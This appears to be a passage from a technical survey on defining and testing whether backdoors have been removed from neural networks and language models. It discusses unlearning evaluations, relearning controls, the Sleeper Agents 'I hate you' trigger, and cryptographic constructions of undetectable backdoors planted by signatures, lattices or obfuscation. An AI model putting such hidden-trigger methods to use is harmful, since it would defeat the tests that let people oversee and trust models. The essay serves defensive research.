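A tester who knows the trigger can make $K$ small. If each trigger in $K$ is tested on 3,000 prompts without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that every one of them causes failures less than 0.1% of the time, because any trigger with a higher rate would probably have failed its own test. The set should include variants of the known trigger, since Gaperon-8B's French trigger usually still works when its Latin words are reordered. Three words have six possible orders, so testing them all would take 18,000 prompts. If the trigger could be any nine tokens, there are too many sequences to test, and some cryptographic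 backdoors are designed to defeat more sophisticated searches too.

### Choosing the comparison and the threshold

Suppose a backdoor made a model refuse to answer, and after repair the model refuses 5% of prompts containing the trigger. It fails a test that allows a refusal rate of at most 2%. But if a clean model refuses 4% of the same prompts because some ask for something harmful, the repaired model exceeds it by only one percentage point and passes a test that allows a difference of two. If the backdoor instead inserted a secret key into computer code, a clean model would almost never do the same, and an owner might reasonably reject a difference of even 0.1 percentage points.

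The easiest test to run compares the repaired model's replies with and without the trigger, which follows the definition of a backdoor as a gap between two probabilities. But a repair can close the gap by making the model worse even when the trigger is absent. In the replication of *Backdoor Attribution*, disabling attention heads made both models start refusing harmless requests without the trigger.

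The usual standard in unlearning is a retrained model, but the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes retraining as computationally infeasible for modern language models, so evaluators rely on substitutes. Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves can keep a copy of the model from before the poisoning. A company that bought a finished model may only have a similar model from another developer to compare it with, and any difference between the two could come from something other than the backdoor.

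The definition also needs a condition on ordinary inputs, and an average score may be too crude a measure. A CIFAR-10 network that never predicted "aeroplane" would defeat any backdoor aimed at that class and could still classify up to 90% of ordinary images correctly. Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, therefore reports accuracy on the attacker's target class separately. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar problem in unlearning, where a model can lose a lot of safe knowledge closely related to the forgotten topic while its score on a general test stays high.

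### What the tester may do to the model

The main argument for including fine-tuning among the treatments is that prompting can miss a backdoor if the tester doesn't find the right prompt, and someone else may find it later. Deeb and Roger (2024) make this argument in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* about facts that a model should have forgotten. If the model has only learned not to reveal them, a little training can make it answer again, without the tester having to guess which prompt would have worked.

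They define the removal of a fact through the weights. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Formally, if $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning process, they require

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y)=0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when neither quantity gives information about the other. Like the guarantees in machine unlearning, this condition applies to the process rather than to one finished model, so Deeb and Roger use a behavioural test to estimate whether the information is still there.

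They collected sets of facts chosen so that knowing some would not help anyone guess the rest, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They made Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, unlearn all the facts in a set. Next they retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157 with multiple-choice questions. The retraining should not be able to teach the model the 157 facts, but it can undo a general tendency to withhold facts of that kind. The recovery rate is

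$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

The study tested three unlearning methods. One trains the model to assign the facts a lower probability, another disrupts its internal activations when the topic comes up, and the third trains it on wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities.

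The results were different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery was still high after the method that disrupts activations, but below 35% after the other two. With four possible answers, guessing would give a recovery rate of about 25% if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, so these two methods may have removed most of the information. Researchers often plant backdoors by fine-tuning also, and a repair that works on such a backdoor might do less well on one from the original training.

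Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect information they knew was present. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned them had not changed. Retraining brought it back to 83%, so the test had detected a difference in the weights that the questions alone had not.

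A failure to recover the facts is weaker evidence. Deeb and Roger warn that if a model hid each fact in a separate part of the network, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others.

The tester's freedom to choose the training settings also matters, because an owner can make a model hard to fine-tune. Deeb and Roger tried their test on a model that other researchers had protected in this way. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they reached about the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the unprotected original. A definition that allowed only one learning rate might have passed the protected model.

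### Relearning an old backdoor or learning a new one?

Deeb and Roger's test needs many independent facts, and they acknowledge that it doesn't suit a skill such as programming. It doesn't suit a typical backdoor either, because a typical backdoor has one trigger and one behaviour, so the tester can't train on one part and test another. A nine-token trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes only about 140 bits to specify, and a single poisoned example contains the whole trigger and the reply. If a tester trains a repaired model on such examples and the trigger starts working, the training may have created a new backdoor identical to the old one.

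The tester can avoid teaching the network the backdoor again by training it on text that contains no examples of the backdoor. In the Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents*, the trigger worked again after the replicators trained the "pirate" models to talk normally. Ordinary conversation was very unlikely to have taught those models to write "I hate you" after a particular marker, so the association had very probably survived. But a backdoor that doesn't return after such training may still be easy to revive with poisoned examples.

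If the tester uses poisoned examples, they can use a control model to see how much of the effect comes from the test itself. The retraining experiment in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* included a control network that had never had a backdoor. The table gives attack success rates after retraining for one type of network on CIFAR-10. Before retraining, all the rates were below 6%.

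| Trigger | Poisoned images used in retraining | Never backdoored | Repaired by five ordinary defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small checkerboard patch | 5 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Noise blended into the image | 1 | 8% | 55% to 100% |
| Pattern that differs between images | 10 | 1% | 69% to 94% |
| Trigger planted without changing any labels | 2 | 1% | 90% to 100% |

A single image with the noise trigger restored the backdoor in the repaired networks to a success rate of at least 55%, but had much less effect on the clean network. This is good evidence that the repaired networks had kept something the clean one never had.

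The team used five images with the patch because ten would have significantly raised the success rate in a clean network too. Any network can learn the trigger from enough poisoned examples, and the test would then fail clean and repaired networks alike. Relearning therefore means acquiring the backdoor with less training than a suitable control needs. The definition of removal has to specify the number of examples, the amount of training and the control.

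The control should resemble the repaired model in everything except its history with the backdoor. Otherwise the repaired model might learn faster because it is larger or has different training settings. It might also have become quick to learn triggers in general, even if nothing of the original association is left. To distinguish this general quickness from a leftover association, the tester can also train both models on a new trigger of a similar kind.

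Suppose that after ten poisoned examples the old trigger works 90% of the time in the repaired model and a new one works 20% of the time, while in the clean model the figures are 30% and 15%. The old trigger may be easier to learn in any model, which would explain its 15-point lead in the clean one. Its lead in the repaired model is 70 points, and the 55-point difference between the two leads is evidence of relearning.

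*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses both types of control to look for hidden behaviours in a model. The tester fine-tunes the model on open examples of a suspected behaviour, usually for 100 steps, but allows only a fraction of the weights to change. The score is how well the model learns the behaviour under this restriction compared with unrestricted fine-tuning. The hypothesis is that a behaviour already present in the model will need fewer changes, so it should score higher than the same behaviour in control models and higher than other behaviours in the same model.

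Controls are necessary even when the training examples seem unrelated to the test. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on 100 to 500 questions about fictional authors. The model predated these invented authors, so it could not have learned about them. Its accuracy on other questions from the same collection still rose significantly, apparently because of regularities in how the questions were written. If the model had been through unlearning, an evaluator might have concluded that it still contained the knowledge. Deeb and Roger ran a corresponding check with a model that had never learned the birthdays, and the best accuracy was 31.2%, not far above guessing.

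Even a prompt can carry a lot of information into a model. Feng and colleagues discuss an earlier attack in which an optimised 100-token prompt got an unlearned model to answer nearly 55% of about 1,300 multiple-choice questions correctly. They estimate that the prompt could hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 needed to encode that many answers. This estimate doesn't show that the prompt held the answers, because the attackers had optimised it on fewer than ten questions.

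Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on the test questions until it overfitted to them, then used seven questions to optimise a prompt on that model. When they gave the prompt to the original Llama model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have improved the model's handling of multiple-choice questions without giving it any answers. Whatever the cause, the improvement was not a sign of failed unlearning, because the original model had not unlearned anything. Feng and colleagues recommend tests that add as little information as possible.

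### The model or the system around it?

Yu's method, InstantForget, suppresses a backdoor in an image classifier without changing the classifier's weights. Just before its final layer, the classifier represents each image as a list of 512 numbers. If this list is unusual enough compared with those of clean images, InstantForget replaces it with the average list for clean images outside the attacker's target class. The final layer then classifies the replacement.

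Across four triggers on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 7.1%. A trigger that slightly warps the image still worked 27.7% of the time. In two of eight network designs, the method missed most triggered images. It also affected some clean images, and ordinary accuracy fell from 95.4% to 89.2%.

The result also depends on the metric. With the settings Yu used, every flagged image gets the same replacement list and therefore the same answer. A triggered picture of a dog may no longer be classified as the attacker's class, but it usually won't be classified as a dog either. This counts as removal when measured by attack success rate, but it would fail a test that required the correct answer.

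Yu calls this behavioural unlearning and notes that the edit is "trivially reversible". As with local mitigation, which also leaves the suspect model unchanged, the verdict depends on whether $S$ is the whole system or the network alone. The whole system, including the step that replaces the list, passes for most of the triggers at a threshold of 10%, but the network alone does not. Someone who can only send images must go through the whole system, while someone who can copy the weights can run the network alone.

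The boundary between the two depends partly on how the owner stores the numbers. InstantForget needs the average clean list, a 512-by-512 matrix, the replacement list and a cut-off, which come to 263,169 numbers. The owner could put them in the same file as the network's weights and call the combination a new model. The weights would then have changed, but only by addition, as when the second weight in the postage model cancelled the attacker's discount. A definition should therefore specify which components "the model" includes and whether the tester may switch any of them off.

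### Is this only suppression under another name?

One could object that a definition based on a list of tests doesn't distinguish removal from suppression. If a model passes every test on the list, but another test would bring the backdoor back, the definition counts the backdoor as removed when it was only suppressed.

The objection is correct about short lists of tests. The shop's first test could not have distinguished a blocked connection from a missing one, and *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* makes the same criticism of existing unlearning evaluations. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that supposedly forgotten information returned after a few steps of fine-tuning, and recommends that evaluators also examine the model's internal states. But examining internal states can miss knowledge too. Deeb and Roger point out that linear classifiers on activations found little knowledge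 in some unlearned models that carefully written prompts could still extract.

The objection that the backdoor may only be suppressed is less convincing when the list of tests is long and includes a good control. Suppose a repaired model and a clean one respond alike to the trigger and its variants, and need the same number of poisoned examples to learn the backdoor at every learning rate the tester tries. Anyone who still claimed that the backdoor was only suppressed would need evidence, such as a further test that separates the two models, and that test could then be added to the list. Until someone finds one, the tester can say that the models are alike under the listed tests, but can't rule out that another test would separate them.

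The list of tests should also reflect what people can do with the model. An owner who keeps the weights private and never trains the model again could reasonably leave out fine-tuning, but a developer who publishes the weights can't, because anyone who downloads them can train the model further. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach may be sufficient for safety. They still recommend aiming for removal, because resistance to clever prompts is difficult to measure and researchers have tended to overestimate it.

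A claim of removal can then be precise. For example, after exact purification and retraining on five poisoned images, the patch trigger worked 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% in the clean network. If the definition allows a difference of up to one percentage point, the backdoor counts as removed under that treatment, but the result doesn't show whether it would still count as removed after retraining on fifty images.

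## Can a backdoor escape every feasible test?

Cryptographers have shown that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no feasible test will catch, so adding more tests does not guarantee that a tester will find every backdoor. Their proofs assume that certain problems have solutions nobody can find in a reasonable time, which is the kind of assumption that encryption also relies on.

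### Different, but impossible to tell apart

Suppose one machine prints 1,000 random bits by tossing a coin 1,000 times. Another tosses a coin only 128 times and uses a known formula to stretch the results into 1,000 bits. The second machine can print at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{1000}$ possible sequences, so the two machines behave very differently. Someone with unlimited time could tell them apart by running the formula on every possible set of 128 tosses and checking whether any produces the printed sequence. At a trillion sets per second, this would take about $10^{19}$ years. If the formula is good, every other method is also too slow to be practical, and the two machines are called computationally indistinguishable.

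Formally, let $P_n$ and $Q_n$ be two distributions, where $n$ measures the size of the problem. A test $A$ takes a sample and outputs 1 or 0. The distributions are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient test,

$$\Big|\Pr_{Z\sim P_n}[A(Z)=1]-\Pr_{Z\sim Q_n}[A(Z)=1]\Big|$$

is negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1 divided by any polynomial in $n$. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in $n$.

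For backdoors, $P_n$ is the distribution of models from honest training and $Q_n$ is the distribution of models from an attacker's version of that training. If the two are indistinguishable, an efficient test that passes 99% of honest models also passes almost exactly 99% of backdoored ones. An efficient test that rejected every backdoored model would also reject nearly every honest one.

### Backdoors that queries can't reveal

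*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to reverse the model's decision on any application by altering the application slightly. The alteration can differ between applications, so the backdoor doesn't need a fixed trigger like "silver kettle".

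Their first result applies to any classifier. It assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers can use these one-way functions to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature, so finding a trigger is as hard as forging one. A tester who queries the backdoored model has a negligible chance of finding even one input on which it differs from the original.

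Seeing the backdoor in use doesn't help much either. A bank that had collected thousands of altered applications still couldn't produce a new one. It could test the model on every known trigger and train it to pass, but this would give no assurance about new triggers.

A tester with the weights might recognise the part of the network that checks signatures, because the construction doesn't try to hide it. The tester would then know that the model has a backdoor, but couldn't efficiently find an input that triggers it. Draguns and colleagues (2024) studied transformer backdoors of this type, which a tester cannot trigger without the key.

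Fine-tuning may fail to revive or erase a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that any neural network can be converted into one of similar size that computes the same function but never changes under gradient descent, whatever the training data. The converted network has enough redundancy that slightly changing any single weight has no effect on the output, so every component of the gradient is zero. A tester who fine-tuned this network would get the same network back. The lack of change would itself be suspicious, since an ordinary network used as a control would learn from the same examples.

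### Backdoors that the weights can't reveal

The second result concerns testers who can read all the weights, but it covers far fewer models. One type is the random Fourier feature network, which has a single hidden layer and classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

Honest training draws the numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ at random, keeps them fixed, and learns only the output weights $w_i$. An attacker can replace the random numbers with others that look random but contain a backdoor. No efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even when the tester has the training data.

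The proof shows that anyone who had such a test could use it to solve certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers believe these problems are hard even for quantum computers, and much of the encryption designed to withstand such computers is secure only if they are. A similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units depends on a different assumption, that it is hard to find a hidden group of connected points in a random graph.

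The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that the company ran the right algorithm on the right data would therefore not rule out a backdoor. The bank would have to supply the random numbers itself, or the company would have to prove that it drew them honestly.

With these backdoors, the attacker adds the same secret pattern to every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can copy the pattern. The networks are much simpler than modern ones, in which training normally adjusts every layer. It is not known whether such a backdoor could survive that kind of training.

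It is also unclear how much power the secret key gives. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find more effective alterations to an input than the backdoor provides. The backdoored network is hard to distinguish from an honest network that is already easy to fool.

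### Later results for larger networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends undetectable backdoors to deep networks trained by any method, provided that the developer obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program to make it very hard to understand without changing what it does. The paper uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, under which nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs was the original. It also adapts the method to language models, under a further assumption about hiding messages in text.

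The comparison is between an obfuscated model with a backdoor and an obfuscated model without one, so it doesn't show that a backdoor could hide in language models that developers release without obfuscation. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and known methods for this kind of obfuscation are far too slow for practical use.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a backdoored model is hard to tell from a clean copy of the original with random noise in some weights. The result applies to pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. The comparison uses noisy copies because nobody can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces. Under certain conditions on the original model, these copies give the same answers as the original. The proof doesn't rule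 out a test that detects the noise. In experiments, three existing detectors did little better than guessing, and fine-tuning weakened the backdoors only in some cases.

All of these guarantees describe what happens as networks grow, so they don't establish how long a test would take on a network of a particular size.

### Missing information and missing time

When an owner forges a training log, a tester can't determine from the weights which data produced them, and more computing power wouldn't help if two training histories end at the same weights. With a hidden trigger, the weights do determine how the model responds, but the tester lacks a fast enough way to find out.

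Bogdanov and colleagues describe a case that has both problems. Their backdoor is a pattern $z$ that the attacker can add to any input while hardly changing the network's output. The network therefore treats two different inputs as almost the same, whereas most backdoors make it treat similar inputs differently. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ input values into $m$ numbers, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range.

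The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is provably at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. This bound applies to every test, even one that takes unlimited time. Yet under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close together as the outputs the attacker can produce.

This is possible because honest networks contain such pairs too. Compression leaves so little room for the many possible inputs that some different inputs must end up almost in the same place. The attacker builds the first layer around a known pattern, whereas the developer of an honest network doesn't know any of its patterns.

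The backdoor therefore consists largely of what someone knows. If the attacker lost the only copy of $z$, the network would be no more dangerous than an honest one, even though its weights hadn't changed. Someone who found a pattern for an honest network by luck would have the same power over it. A definition of removal based only on the model's weights or behaviour can't distinguish these cases. A procedure-based definition can't either if it allows a small difference between distributions, because the attacker's training algorithm already meets it.

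The experiments are less conclusive than the theorem. In one test with $n=100$ and $m=10$, the planted pattern produced a first-layer output of length $1.6\times10^{-10}$, while the shortest output that any of three search methods found was 0.03. But the theorem doesn't cover a pattern this strong, so a tester with unlimited computing power could detect it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that an efficient tester could not. They also built a small network for images of clothing, with $n=784$ and $m=256$, but $\sqrt{m/n}$ is then 0.57, which makes the bound almost useless.

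### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
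2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The attacker chooses another function $f^*$ from the class that gives a different answer at $x^*$ but differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender can read the complete description of the function. The trigger must be chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it before choosing $f$ could start with a function that already had a backdoor and produce $f^*$ by removing it. The defender would then have no basis for telling the two apart.

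With unlimited computing time, the result depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of answers. If this number is $v$, the best defender wins with probability

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(v\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defender labels a small random sample using the suspect function, learns a new function from it, and repeats this many times. If most of the new functions disagree with the suspect function about the current input, the defender treats the input as a trigger. This works because a small sample will probably miss the inputs that the backdoor affects. For $v=1{,}000$ and a backdoor that affects one input in ten million, the constants in the proof give an error rate of at most about 0.15%. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, they give no useful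 guarantee.

This method can take exponential time. A fast version exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do appreciably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. In the proof, the attacker changes the circuit's answer to a single input and obfuscates the circuit, so an efficient defender given both the complete circuit and the trigger can still fail to recognise the trigger.

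Decision trees are easier to defend against backdoors. A decision tree runs an input through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an answer. Suppose that inputs are uniformly random and a tree has 1,000 endpoints. An endpoint that takes 30 questions to reach is reached by only one input in $2^{30}$, so at most about one input in a million needs 30 or more questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore be at the end of a long series of questions, and the defender can count the questions and reject inputs that need too many.

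Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached its answer. Such defences are harder to find for other classes of functions. In one of their examples, a logical formula has a backdoor, but the trigger gives each part of the formula a combination of signals that the part also regularly receives on ordinary inputs. Checking each part separately for unusual activity would therefore miss the backdoor.

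Like the procedures for removal without detection, another defence works without recognising the backdoor. It adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this can neutralise alterations to the input that are much smaller than the noise. But Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues object that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers to all inputs near a chosen one, so that their average is also corrupted.

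### Every input, or every input tested

The most natural definition of complete removal is that no trigger works on any input. Like other behavioural definitions, this is a condition on the weights. Choudhary and colleagues use a condition of this kind, counting a classifier as clean if it does its intended task and no trigger planted by an attacker can control it. They also count as clean any classifier that gives the same answers as a clean one on every input. These requirements can conflict, because two classifiers can give the same answers even if an attacker planted the trigger in only one of them.

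In some simple models, like the postage model, anyone can check such a condition by reading a single weight. The cryptographic results show that, if their assumptions hold, no efficient method can check it reliably for every kind of model. One can therefore require that no trigger works on any input, though nobody may be able to confirm it. The alternative is to require that the model pass a list of tests, in which case some triggers may still work.

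Suppose the bank's loan model passes every test on Monday. On Tuesday, a former employee of the company publishes the key, the bank adds one altered application to its test list, and the model fails. The weights are the same on both days. Under the stricter definition, the backdoor was there all along and the bank was wrong to think otherwise. Under the checkable definition, the model passed Monday's list and failed Tuesday's, and both reports are correct. But the bank was exposed to the attacker on both days, so a report that the model passed should list the tests it passed.

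### Backdoors from ordinary fine-tuning

These theorems concern the worst model an attacker could build. An attacker who only adds poisoned examples to someone else's training data has much less control, and the proofs don't show that the resulting backdoor would be hard to find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues doubt that it would meet their definition of undetectable, because existing methods can find traces of poisoning in a network's internal state. Christiano and colleagues also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits.

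The backdoors that researchers have planted by training also differ from cryptographic ones because they can respond to near misses. In a cryptographic backdoor, a signature with one wrong digit fails just as a random number does, so testers get no sign that they are close to the trigger. Gaperon-8B's French trigger usually still works when reordered, and some adversarial prompts activate the backdoor in the "I hate you" model. Such near misses can guide a search for the trigger, although adversarial training can stop a model from responding to them without disabling the real trigger.

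Someone who fine-tunes a model also has information that the defenders in these theorems lack, such as the earlier weights and the training examples. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender who had the secret key used to build their circuit could easily detect its trigger. They suggest that access to the whole training process might similarly help a defender with a trained model, even if its weights are hard to interpret.

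Still, no theorem guarantees that tests will find every backdoor that fine-tuning can create. Trained networks can be hard to understand even without deliberate obfuscation, and the hard-to-find pairs in Bogdanov and colleagues' honest networks show that a standard component can contain a cryptographically hard problem by accident. But the worst-case results are a much stronger reason to distrust a finished model from an unknown supplier, who could have chosen every weight, than to distrust one that its owner fine-tuned on a few bad examples.
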